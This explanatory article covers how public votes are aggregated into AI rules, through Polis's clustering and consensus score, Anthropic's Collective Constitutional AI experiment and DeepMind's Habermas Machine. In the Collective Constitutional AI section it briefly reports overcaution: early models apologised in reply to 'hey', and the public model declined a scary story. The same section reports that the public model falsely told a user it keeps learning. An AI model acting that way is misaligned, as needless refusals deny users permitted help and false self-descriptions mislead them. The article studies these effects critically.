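# Public input and deliberation as ways of deciding how AI should behave

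## How can many people's views be combined into rules for an AI, and how does Polis do it?

Public input into AI behaviour means asking members of the public how an AI system should act and turning their answers into something a developer can use, such as a list of rules, a policy, or a single text that a group can endorse. Developers and researchers have run such exercises since 2023. Anthropic and about a thousand US adults used Polis, an online voting platform, to write principles for a language model. OpenAI paid outside teams to try their own processes. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements for participants to rank. They tested it on UK policy questions, not on AI behaviour.

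All these exercises have to deal with the fact that people who disagree about religion, politics or medicine use the same model, which has to behave in some way when they ask about those things. Ordinary training already settles such disagreements, mostly out of public view. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really disagree, fitting one reward model to all of them is a way of choosing between their views. In an idealised case with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting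 rule in which an answer's score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The developer can end up using this rule without anyone having chosen it. If the developer instead writes the rules down as a constitution, a list of principles used to train a language model, someone still has to decide whose principles go in.

Preference aggregation is the general name for combining many people's preferences into one collective judgement or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* places it at the centre of a field that runs from Borda and Condorcet to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. A social choice rule is a procedure that takes people's votes or rankings and returns a winner or a collective ranking; majority rule is the familiar case. A social welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome from how well each person or group fares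 under it, for example by sum, product or minimum. (Arrow used the phrase differently, for methods that turn individual rankings into a collective one.)

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses which humans should give input, what type of feedback to collect, and how to aggregate and use it. The organiser of any public-input process therefore makes four choices, each of which can change the result: who takes part, what they vote on, how the votes are counted, and how the result becomes training material. Counting is a good place to begin because it involves the most mathematics.

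### Three winners from the same votes

Suppose a population has two groups, A with 70% of the people and B with 30%, and everyone votes on three candidate rules for a chatbot. A rule's approval rate is the share of people voting on it who agree with it.

| Statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 40% | **0.785** | 0.40 | 0.38 |
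| Y | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.49 |
| Z | 60% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.60 | **0.54** |

X wins on overall approval, Y wins on the minimum across groups, and Z wins on the product. No one has changed a vote.

Each score corresponds to a known idea about welfare. Overall approval is utilitarian, since it treats every "agree" as one unit of benefit and adds up the units. The minimum follows John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks social arrangements by the position of the worst off. The product is close to Nash welfare, which *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines as the geometric mean of the parties' values. For a fixed set of groups, a product and an equally weighted geometric mean always give the same ranking.

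The correspondence is looser than it looks, because overall approval treats people equally while the other two scores treat groups equally. Averaging the two group rates without regard to size makes Z the winner, with 0.75. Weighting the geometric mean by group size makes X the winner again, with 0.73 against 0.70 for Y and 0.68 for Z. Much of the difference between these scores therefore comes from whether a group with 30% of the people gets 30% of the weight or half of it.

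An "agree" vote counts the same whether the rule would change the participant's life or they clicked in passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian sum requires comparing gains between people, and a Rawlsian minimum, which looks at the welfare of the worst-off person, requires comparing their levels of welfare. Approval votes don't provide the information needed for either comparison.

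Polis uses the product of the groups' approval rates. The best-known use of the minimum, the lowest rate in any group, is on Remesh, a commercial platform for large online discussions. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used it to find points of consensus from which to write policies for AI assistants. Remesh's groups are usually demographic, and the organisers name them in advance. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that, in work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the organisers kept statements whose lowest approval in any such group passed a threshold. They saw a risk in relying on this when the list of demographic groups is long, and added a second method.

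Both platforms look for bridging statements, which are approved by people who otherwise disagree, but they differ on what counts as more bridging. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider 100 people split 70/30 and a statement with exactly 60 approvers, and ask which division of approvers between the groups scores highest. The minimum of the two approval rates is highest when 60% of each group approves, or 42 people from the large group and 18 from the small one. The product of the rates is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is the whole minority but only 43% of the majority. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when 60% of each group approves. Each vote from the smaller group moves that group's approval rate further, so the product can be higher when more of the approvers come from it, which is why Z beat Y in the table.

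It is less clear how often the choice of formula matters in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds that the minimum and the product track each other closely on Polis data with two opinion groups. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an experiment that used a utilitarian, a Rawlsian and a Nash-type function to choose between machine-written group statements. It found no detectable difference in how participants rated the results, and even the utilitarian version had raised the lowest ratings. These findings don't make the three scores interchangeable, but they suggest examining more closely how the groups are formed.

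### From votes to opinion groups

In Polis, they come from the votes themselves. Polis is open-source software that dates from 2012. It became known through Taiwan, where the public consultation process vTaiwan used it in 2015 to discuss regulating Uber. Its developers describe the method in Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), *Polis*.

In Polis, the organiser, or convener, describes a topic and writes some opening statements. Participants then see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone, which leaves little opportunity for quarrelling. The convener can reject statements, and under "strict" moderation no statement appears until a moderator accepts it. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected the voting records of 119 real Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants,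 and found that conveners had written a median of 23 statements before opening the conversation. About half the conversations whose moderation policy was known used strict moderation.

Nobody is expected to vote on everything, so the software has to decide who sees what. It draws the next statement at random, with weights given by

$$\text{priority} = \left[\,a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

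where *S* is the number of votes the statement has so far, *a* is the estimated share of agrees, *p* is the estimated share of passes, and *E* ("extremity") measures how strongly the statement separates participants on the opinion map. The last factor helps new statements: it starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes. The factor *a* means that statements people like get shown more. Gelauff works out that after ten votes a statement with only agrees has 121 times the weight of a statement with only disagrees, if their extremity is the same. The votes are therefore some way from a random sample of what people would say about each statement. The formula has not always been in force either. Before January 2018 every statement had equal weight, and from March 2025 to July 2026 a bug made the weights equal again, so conversations from different years come out of somewhat different procedures.

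Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes. Most of the remaining cells are usually empty, and Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. In Gelauff's collection, the median conversation has 128 statements and the median number of votes per participant is about 32. If a participant voted on 32 of 128 statements, three-quarters of the values in their row would be averages.

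Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so someone with few votes ends up near the middle of the map whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the middle by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements voted on), which is 2 for someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing data "somewhat ad hoc" and say that the way Polis chooses which statements to show each participant violates the assumptions behind it.

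Polis draws the map using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which participants' rows differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most. Polis discards all other directions. In the Uber consultation, where 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after filtering, the first direction was recognisably support for or opposition to Uber and captured 22% of the variation. The second captured 6.2%. The other 72% is presumably a mixture of noise and real disagreement on narrower questions, and the groups cannot reflect any of it. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the method was not designed for binary data such as votes.

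Next, Polis divides the map into opinion groups, which are clusters of participants who voted alike. It uses an algorithm called k-means, which places *k* centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, and moves the centres to reduce their distances from the participants assigned to them. Because *k* must be set beforehand, Polis tries every value from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, a measure of how close participants are to their own cluster compared with other clusters. Polis changes the number of groups it displays only after a new value has scored best four times in a row.

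Because the search starts at two groups, the software looks for a division even among people who broadly agree. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 75% had exactly two. The groups also depend partly on earlier results, because each update starts from the previous one as votes arrive. When Gelauff clustered the final votes from scratch, under the same limits on *k*, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upward. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups.

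### The group-aware consensus score

With the groups in hand, Polis ranks the statements. Its score, group-aware consensus, is the product of a statement's estimated approval rates in all opinion groups:

$$C(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here *N* is the number of people in group *g* who voted on statement *c*, including passes, and *N*<sub>agree</sub> is the number who agreed. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator pulls the estimate toward one half, most strongly when few people have voted. If 17 of 20 voters agree, the estimate is 18/22, or 0.82. If nobody in the group has voted on the statement, the estimate is 0.5.

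The formula is meant to stop a large group from overriding smaller ones. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group, if united against a statement, can keep its score low however enthusiastic the other groups are. Group size enters the formula only through the smoothing, so a cluster of 50 people and a cluster of 5,000 contribute one factor each. This strongly protects a minority that the clustering finds. But a minority that k-means has placed within a larger cluster gets no factor of its own, and its objections count only as a few "disagree" votes among many.

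The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 85% approval in every group scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. If an organiser keeps every statement above a fixed score, the same level of support can pass in one conversation and fail in another.

This can change the ranking, even though every statement in a conversation is scored across the same groups. Suppose the algorithm splits group A in the table into two halves that vote identically. Nobody's opinion has changed, but A's approval rate now enters the product twice. X scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.36, Y scores 0.34 and Z scores 0.32, so the order changes from Z, Y, X to X, Y, Z. Ranking statements by their lowest approval rate in any group would give the same order before and after the split.

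### A test on French ballots

Blair and colleagues object to this reliance on a single division into groups. Their alternative uses every statement to divide people, without a map or clustering. To score statement *x*, it takes another statement *y*, separates the people who approve *y* from those who don't, and measures how well *x* does in both groups. It repeats this with each other statement as *y* and averages the results.

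One still has to choose a formula for each split, and the paper offers two. The *p*-mean ranges from overall approval (*p* = 1) through a size-weighted geometric mean (*p* = 0) to the minimum (*p* = −∞), so choosing *p* reopens the argument over sum, product and minimum. Pairwise disagreement, which is closer to Polis, multiplies the numbers of approvers on the two sides. This is equivalent to taking every pair of people who approve a statement and adding up the share of statements on which the two vote differently. A statement therefore does well if many people approve it and those people often disagree on other statements.

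They also prove that any score meeting three conditions must be an average over splits of this kind. Two of the conditions are mild, requiring only that the score stay the same if voters are renamed or the whole electorate is duplicated. The third requires the score over two combined sets of statements to be the weighted average of the scores over each. That comes close to assuming the averaging, so the theorem clarifies the approach more than it provides an independent reason to adopt it.

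The evidence against Polis comes from experiments by Blair and colleagues. They needed complete votes, which Polis conversations don't provide, so they used approval ballots collected during French presidential elections, on which voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval, at 47%, and the voters who approved him varied in their other choices. Both of the new scores ranked him first, but the Polis rule ranked him 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first, although she had lower approval and a less varied set of approvers.

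This comparison used the minimum as its *p*-mean, which is Remesh's formula, and applied it to many splits. Bayrou did badly because of the particular clustering. A separate check also suggests that scores depend on the clustering. On one real Polis conversation with 371 statements, the researchers reproduced the official scores exactly when they used Polis's own groups. When they ran k-means themselves, imitating Polis as closely as they could, some scores changed by as much as 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

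The 2007 result is the most striking in the paper, but it is not typical. On the 2002 ballots, the Polis rule and the *p*-mean chose the same winner. On three smaller datasets (two groups of voters in a poster competition, and a university's choice of tutorials), all the rankings largely agreed.

A further experiment removed votes from the French ballots and compared each new ranking with the ranking from complete data. The observation rate is the share of all possible participant-statement votes that were cast. When the researchers removed votes at random, the Polis rankings became noticeably unreliable below a rate of one half, while the new scores held up well. When they imitated Polis's routing, the Polis rankings at low rates tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete data. The median observation rate is 15.5% among the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data.

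Those figures are less comparable than they look. At 15.5%, a voter facing 12 candidates has about two votes left, whereas a Polis participant who has seen 15.5% of 128 statements has cast about twenty. The re-implementation also drops voters with fewer than seven votes, as Polis does. If the researchers applied that filter to the thinned ballots, as their description suggests, almost no one in the 2007 data would have remained to be clustered, and part of the collapse would come from the short list of candidates. They also simulated the routing and ran the clustering once on the final votes, whereas Polis updates as it goes. Some real conversations are also less sparse. In the open-ended conversations that Gelauff examined, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements, but in those with a small, closed set the figure was 93%.

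Actual Polis data has no true ranking to recover, so Blair and colleagues could only compare the statements that each score ranked first. In a discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and an observation rate of 15.7%, the three scores produced three different winners, so an organiser drafting rules from the top of the list would have started with a different statement under each score. The top statement under the Polis rule was a worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less (59% approval). Under the *p*-mean, it was a demand that no business be able to pay less than a livable wage (63%). Under pairwise disagreement, it was the view that the measure was an imperfect but good start on inequality (72%).

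The method averages over splits and counts every statement as one dividing line, so a subject with twenty statements shapes the scores far more than a subject with two. Blair and colleagues think this mostly helps the method, because contentious issues attract more statements and moderators remove the irrelevant ones. But this weighting also gives the people who write and moderate the statements a say in which disagreements a winning statement must bridge.

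## What did Collective Constitutional AI put into a model, and whose choices shaped it?

In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic used Polis to write principles for a language model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

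Collective Constitutional AI used a training method that Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had introduced to train a harmless assistant without people labelling harmful answers. First the model drafts answers, critiques them against written principles and revises them, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Then the model produces pairs of answers, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on those picks instead of on annotators' judgements of harm. Changing the list of principles changes what the grader picks, so Anthropic could use the same method with the public's list in place of its own.

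### Who took part and what they could vote on

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers couldn't match on race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't track it. They also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people submitted off-topic or meaningless text.

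Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not skew the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading and talking about it, so the filter probably excluded many of those 58% too. Matching on age and income does not correct for this if people who follow AI news want different things from a chatbot than other people of the same age and income.

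The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like, and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants added many more statements and only the first voters were especially likely to see the seeds, but the published lists suggest otherwise. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution in nearly the same words, including five of the seven that came from Anthropic's. One of these five is that the AI should respect the human rights to freedom, universal equality and fair treatment. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers' October 2023 account of the experiment, gives it as the first example of a public principle resembling the company's. Participants approved it and could have voted it down, but the resemblance exists because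 the organisers included it among the seeds.

Participants could add a rule only after voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. The first contributors had therefore read every seed statement before they wrote anything.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them and removed about three-quarters, leaving 275 as candidates for the constitution. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense. CIP also removed statements it considered technically infeasible or about product features. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair description of a 2023 chatbot, but the statement also expresses a view on whether an AI should inform on its users, and a vote would have shown how many people shared it.

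Anthropic reports that before settling on Polis, the team built a prototype on another platform, All Our Ideas, and debated the choice up to the launch. All Our Ideas asks people to choose between pairs of statements, which would have produced a different kind of ranking.

### A cut-off taken from the length of Anthropic's constitution

Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002 because the published chart includes participants whom the organisers later removed as invalid.) The organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They matched that number to keep the new document close in length and density to one they knew worked in training. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A longer Anthropic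 constitution would have lowered the cut-off and let in more of the public's statements.

With two groups, a statement could get in with about 85% approval in each, or with 95% in one and just over 76% in the other. It needed at least 72% in both, so if 28% of the smaller group (about a tenth of all participants) disagreed or passed, the statement failed even if everyone else agreed with it.

A bare majority could not get anything into this constitution, so one criticism of the experiment seems slightly inaccurate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which principles chosen by most participants govern. The high bar does, however, exclude contested rules. The organisers had tagged eight of the seeds in advance as potentially controversial, including rules on protecting free speech even when the content is offensive, prioritising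 marginalised communities, respecting non-Western perspectives and supporting democracy. None of the eight is in the final text as written, and the closest principle there is one against expanding on conspiracy theories. Nine of the thirteen other seeds survived.

Huang and colleagues list some of the excluded statements in an appendix. Several had little support from anyone, including "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion", "AI should not give advice" and a statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others, one putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare, were excluded because the opinion groups disagreed about them. The organisers wrote both of these as seed statements, though the appendix presents them as conflicting statements from the public.

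If the constitution has no rule on a subject such as free speech or individual liberty, the chatbot's answers depend on the rest of its training and on how the grader applies vaguer principles such as "most fair and impartial". The public therefore had the least influence on the subjects it disagreed about, even though such disagreement is why it matters who writes the rules.

Huang and colleagues interpret the votes more hopefully. The shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes on the median statement were 75 percentage points apart, and the researchers suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". That conclusion seems too strong to draw from approval of rules like "AI should be respectful", which hardly anyone would oppose. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

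There is also the question of how well the votes could separate the statements near the cut-off. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 per person does not fit these totals. Dividing the votes by the 1,127 submitted statements does give 34, which may be where the figure comes from.) The observation rate was at most

$$\frac{38{,}252}{1{,}002\times 275}\approx 0.139$$

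or about 14%. It was lower if some of the votes went to statements that CIP later removed. This is higher than in the Taiwanese ridesharing discussion, where *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) puts the figure at roughly 5%, but it is well inside the range where Blair and colleagues found Polis rankings unreliable in their simulations.

Chance could have decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included. At that rate, a statement received about 139 votes on average, some 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If its true approval was 85% in both groups, chance variation in who voted on it would give its score a standard error of roughly 0.05, even if the groups were correct and voters saw statements at random. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off was close to the middle of the list. Chance could easily account for the difference between a statement that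 scored 0.70 and was left out and one that scored 0.74 and was included. Statements near the top score of 0.96 would have been included regardless. The organisers considered keeping every statement and giving higher-scoring ones more weight in training, which would have made small differences in score matter less, but they chose a cut-off to keep the two constitutions comparable.

### From statements to training instructions

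The organisers then merged overlapping statements into combined versions that no participant had voted on. Three people did this independently and settled their differences by consensus. For example, they turned ten statements about objectivity and bias into four, and combined three about racism, sexism and discrimination into one rule.

Merging also changed how much weight each idea received, because an idea that appears in several principles shapes more of the training comparisons. Huang and colleagues did not want to give an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. They kept the repetitions in Anthropic's constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times. Anthropic concedes that keeping the public's duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that the team was not sure it had made the right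 trade-off.

Finally, the organisers rewrote each rule as an instruction to the grader, usually beginning "Choose the response that...". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." These small edits turned rules about how an AI should behave into comparisons between two pieces of text, which can change what a rule does. One principle in the final list is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked the model trained on this list for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The person who first proposed the rule may have been worried about frightening machines, not horror stories.

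Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and added that more data made it smarter. The other model answered, more accurately, that its initial training had fixed its knowledge. The public constitution also contains several principles about truthfulness, but they evidently did not prevent the first model's claim. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers show what can happen but not how often.

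Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. The organisers tagged each principle with its main idea and judged that about half the concepts overlapped. The public's list emphasises objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles describe behaviour to encourage, while the company's list concentrates on behaviour to avoid.

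The company's list includes rules missing from the public's list, such as not giving the impression of medical authority and choosing responses suitable for children. It also has four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The organisers offered participants a seed statement on non-Western perspectives, but it did not make the final list, which is one visible effect of choosing US adults as the public.

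### Two models that differed only in their constitutions

The researchers trained a "Public" model and a "Standard" model, both the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model. They used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so that only the constitutions differed, and included Claude Instant 1.2 as a rough check that the training had worked. These 2023 models have long since been surpassed, so their scores are now useful only for comparing them with each other.

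| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, language understanding (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo; see below) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Changing the constitution did not make the model less capable, and raters found the two models about equally helpful. The last row is harder to interpret. Its gap of 22 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. In the version published at the FAccT conference, Huang and colleagues label the row "Harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness in the text, and they explain the gap as people finding the Standard model "slightly more helpful". They describe asking raters about harmlessness, so the row more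 likely shows a small advantage for the Standard model. They call the difference only just statistically significant. The October 2023 account had reported no significant differences, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo to policymakers from that December, said that people found the models "equally helpful and harmless".

The Public model's clearest advantage was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, a difference Anthropic describes as clear but small. The reduction was particularly large for disability, which the researchers think may come from the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. A general habit of not taking sides might also help on such a test. The researchers trained only one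 model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would have varied between training runs.

Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of different groups of Americans. The Public model, whose constitution came from the US public, scored 2 to 3 points lower than the Standard model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, and a refusal doesn't resemble any answer that survey respondents give. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a low score on this test does not mean that the model fails to reflect what they wanted.

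The organisers' choices during training also affected the outcome. They used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can do little if no training prompt raises the subject. Their first versions were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, a setting that participants had not voted on and that mattered much more than the team had expected.

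### The organisers' defence and the missing measurement

Huang and colleagues defend the experiment mainly as a fair procedure. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI principles should come from a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. They note that every participant could contribute and vote on equal terms. They tried to edit as little as possible, and they published the anonymised votes and the code. CIP called the outcome a success but described the work as "necessarily imperfect".

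Publishing the lists deserves credit, because without them nobody could trace the seed statements into the final constitution. The appeal to equal votes is weaker, because participants had equal votes only on the statements that CIP let through and had no vote on the screening, the cut-off, the merging or the training.

The researchers admit several other limits. Participants could not discuss the rules with one another and saw no examples of how a model might apply them. The process did not record which rules people thought most important or settle what should happen when principles conflict, as when one favours answering "without filter" and another opposes advice on unlawful acts. Most seriously, the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They had benchmark scores and hand-picked conversations, which are consistent with the constitution having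 had an effect but don't show how many of the 75 principles made a difference.

Later researchers have worked on this gap, using their own models. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reused the 20 statements from the experiment that participants most agreed with and the 20 they most disagreed with. They left out the finished public constitution because researchers had modified its wording. They added principles from other sources, for a total of 185, and tested them on 1,800 conversations by having a language model choose between two answers according to each principle. Positively framed principles led to choices closer to people's own preferences. But after fine-tuning, models followed negatively framed principles well and struggled with positive ones. If that holds for other models, the public's preference for encouraging good behaviour produced a constitution that is harder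 to train into a model.

A developer who accepts the public's list of principles word for word can still change the result by choosing how a grader applies it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same set of principles to choose between answers: asking a language model for an overall judgement, and taking a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time.

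Some tests now directly measure how well a model follows a constitution. *Reflect* (2026) uses a language model to rate how well responses conform to each principle. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes ConstitutionEval, a set of questions whose correct answers follow from a given constitution. On a sample of 240 questions, a strong general-purpose model scored 94.2% without the constitution and 98.3% with it. A model can agree with most of a list of widely accepted principles without being trained on that list, so a high score on a public constitution would not show that public input had changed the model. A better test would compare the Public and Standard models on principles that appear in only one of their constitutions.

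The format of Claude's constitution has also changed. The current version, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed in a February interview for the legal publication Lawfare, is a 20,000-word document that relies more on practical judgement than on rigid rules. The public would find it harder to write such a text by voting on one-line statements.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a participatory constitution for the users of a Danish national model, with a way to keep contested rules like those the 2023 cut-off removed. Each provision would be labelled settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with a record of who supported each and why. A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed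 deliberation, belonged to a recognisable constituency and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The two seeds about liberty and the common good might have qualified. The proposal leaves what a model does with a contested provision to be decided in training and deployment, for instance whether it presents the range of views or follows the main version by default.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as those acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. This is some evidence that the process resists sabotage, but the result depends heavily on who sits on the committee, and simulated citizens cannot show what Danes would want from a model.

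## How does the Habermas Machine pick a group statement, and does it protect minorities?

In the Habermas Machine, a language model merges participants' opinions into a group statement, and the participants vote on the result. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI instead merged the public's rules themselves, and no participant voted on the merged versions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and experiments with a total of 5,734 UK participants. The questions were about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service, not how an AI should behave.

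### From five opinions to one text

A group of about five people considers a question, and each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words. A language model uses all of them to draft 16 candidate group statements, each meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained on statements earlier participants had rated highly.

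A second, smaller model, the personalised reward model, uses what each member wrote to predict how that member would rank these 16 drafts, which the members don't see. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings and keeps the winning draft. It repeats this to produce several winners, usually four, which the members then rank themselves. The same rule picks the top one from their rankings.

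Each member next writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, narrows them down with another simulated election, and asks the members to rank those that remain. Finally, each member chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revision. The cycle takes about 15 minutes per question.

The members never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues compare this to caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party separately before proposing a settlement.

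### Why the designers count rankings

An earlier DeepMind system, the subject of *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also drafted 16 candidates and predicted how members would react. But it predicted a score for how much each member would agree with each draft, and combined the scores with a social welfare function:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

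Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is member *i*'s predicted agreement and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 it gives the utilitarian average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score in the group, the Rawlsian minimum. The statements depended on who had contributed. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members rated their agreement with the result about half a point lower than the others did on a seven-point scale.

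The formula only makes sense if one person's rating of 5 means the same as another's. The 2022 paper assumed this for simplicity. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the developers call the assumption questionable and add that participants could exploit it by overstating how much they like or dislike an option.

Suppose the model predicts that four members would score draft X at 5 and draft Y at 4, and that the fifth would score X at 3 and Y at 5. X wins by 23 points to 21. If the fifth member writes a furious opinion and the model instead predicts a score of 1 for X and 7 for Y, Y wins by 23 to 21. With rankings, X wins by four votes to one in both cases. But rankings, like "agree" votes on Polis, don't record how strongly members feel, even when their anger is sincere.

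The Habermas Machine combines rankings using the Schulze method, which elects any option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Sometimes no option does, because majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The method then compares chains of head-to-head wins, rating each chain by its weakest win. It elects an option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

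The designers wanted a voting rule whose result would not change because some drafts were nearly identical, since a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times is likely to repeat itself. If people voted only for their favourite, two almost identical drafts with a combined 60% support could get 30% each and lose to a draft with 40%. Under the Schulze method, adding a copy of a draft does not change whether that draft or one of its rivals wins, provided every voter ranks the copies next to each other.

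### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced one. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the machine and the mediators.

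Three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, went through the full cycle, including critiques. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. People may like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everybody wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques themselves seem to have helped.

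The researchers also tested whether people's own views had changed. They defined group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position (such as "Taxes are too high") and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions.

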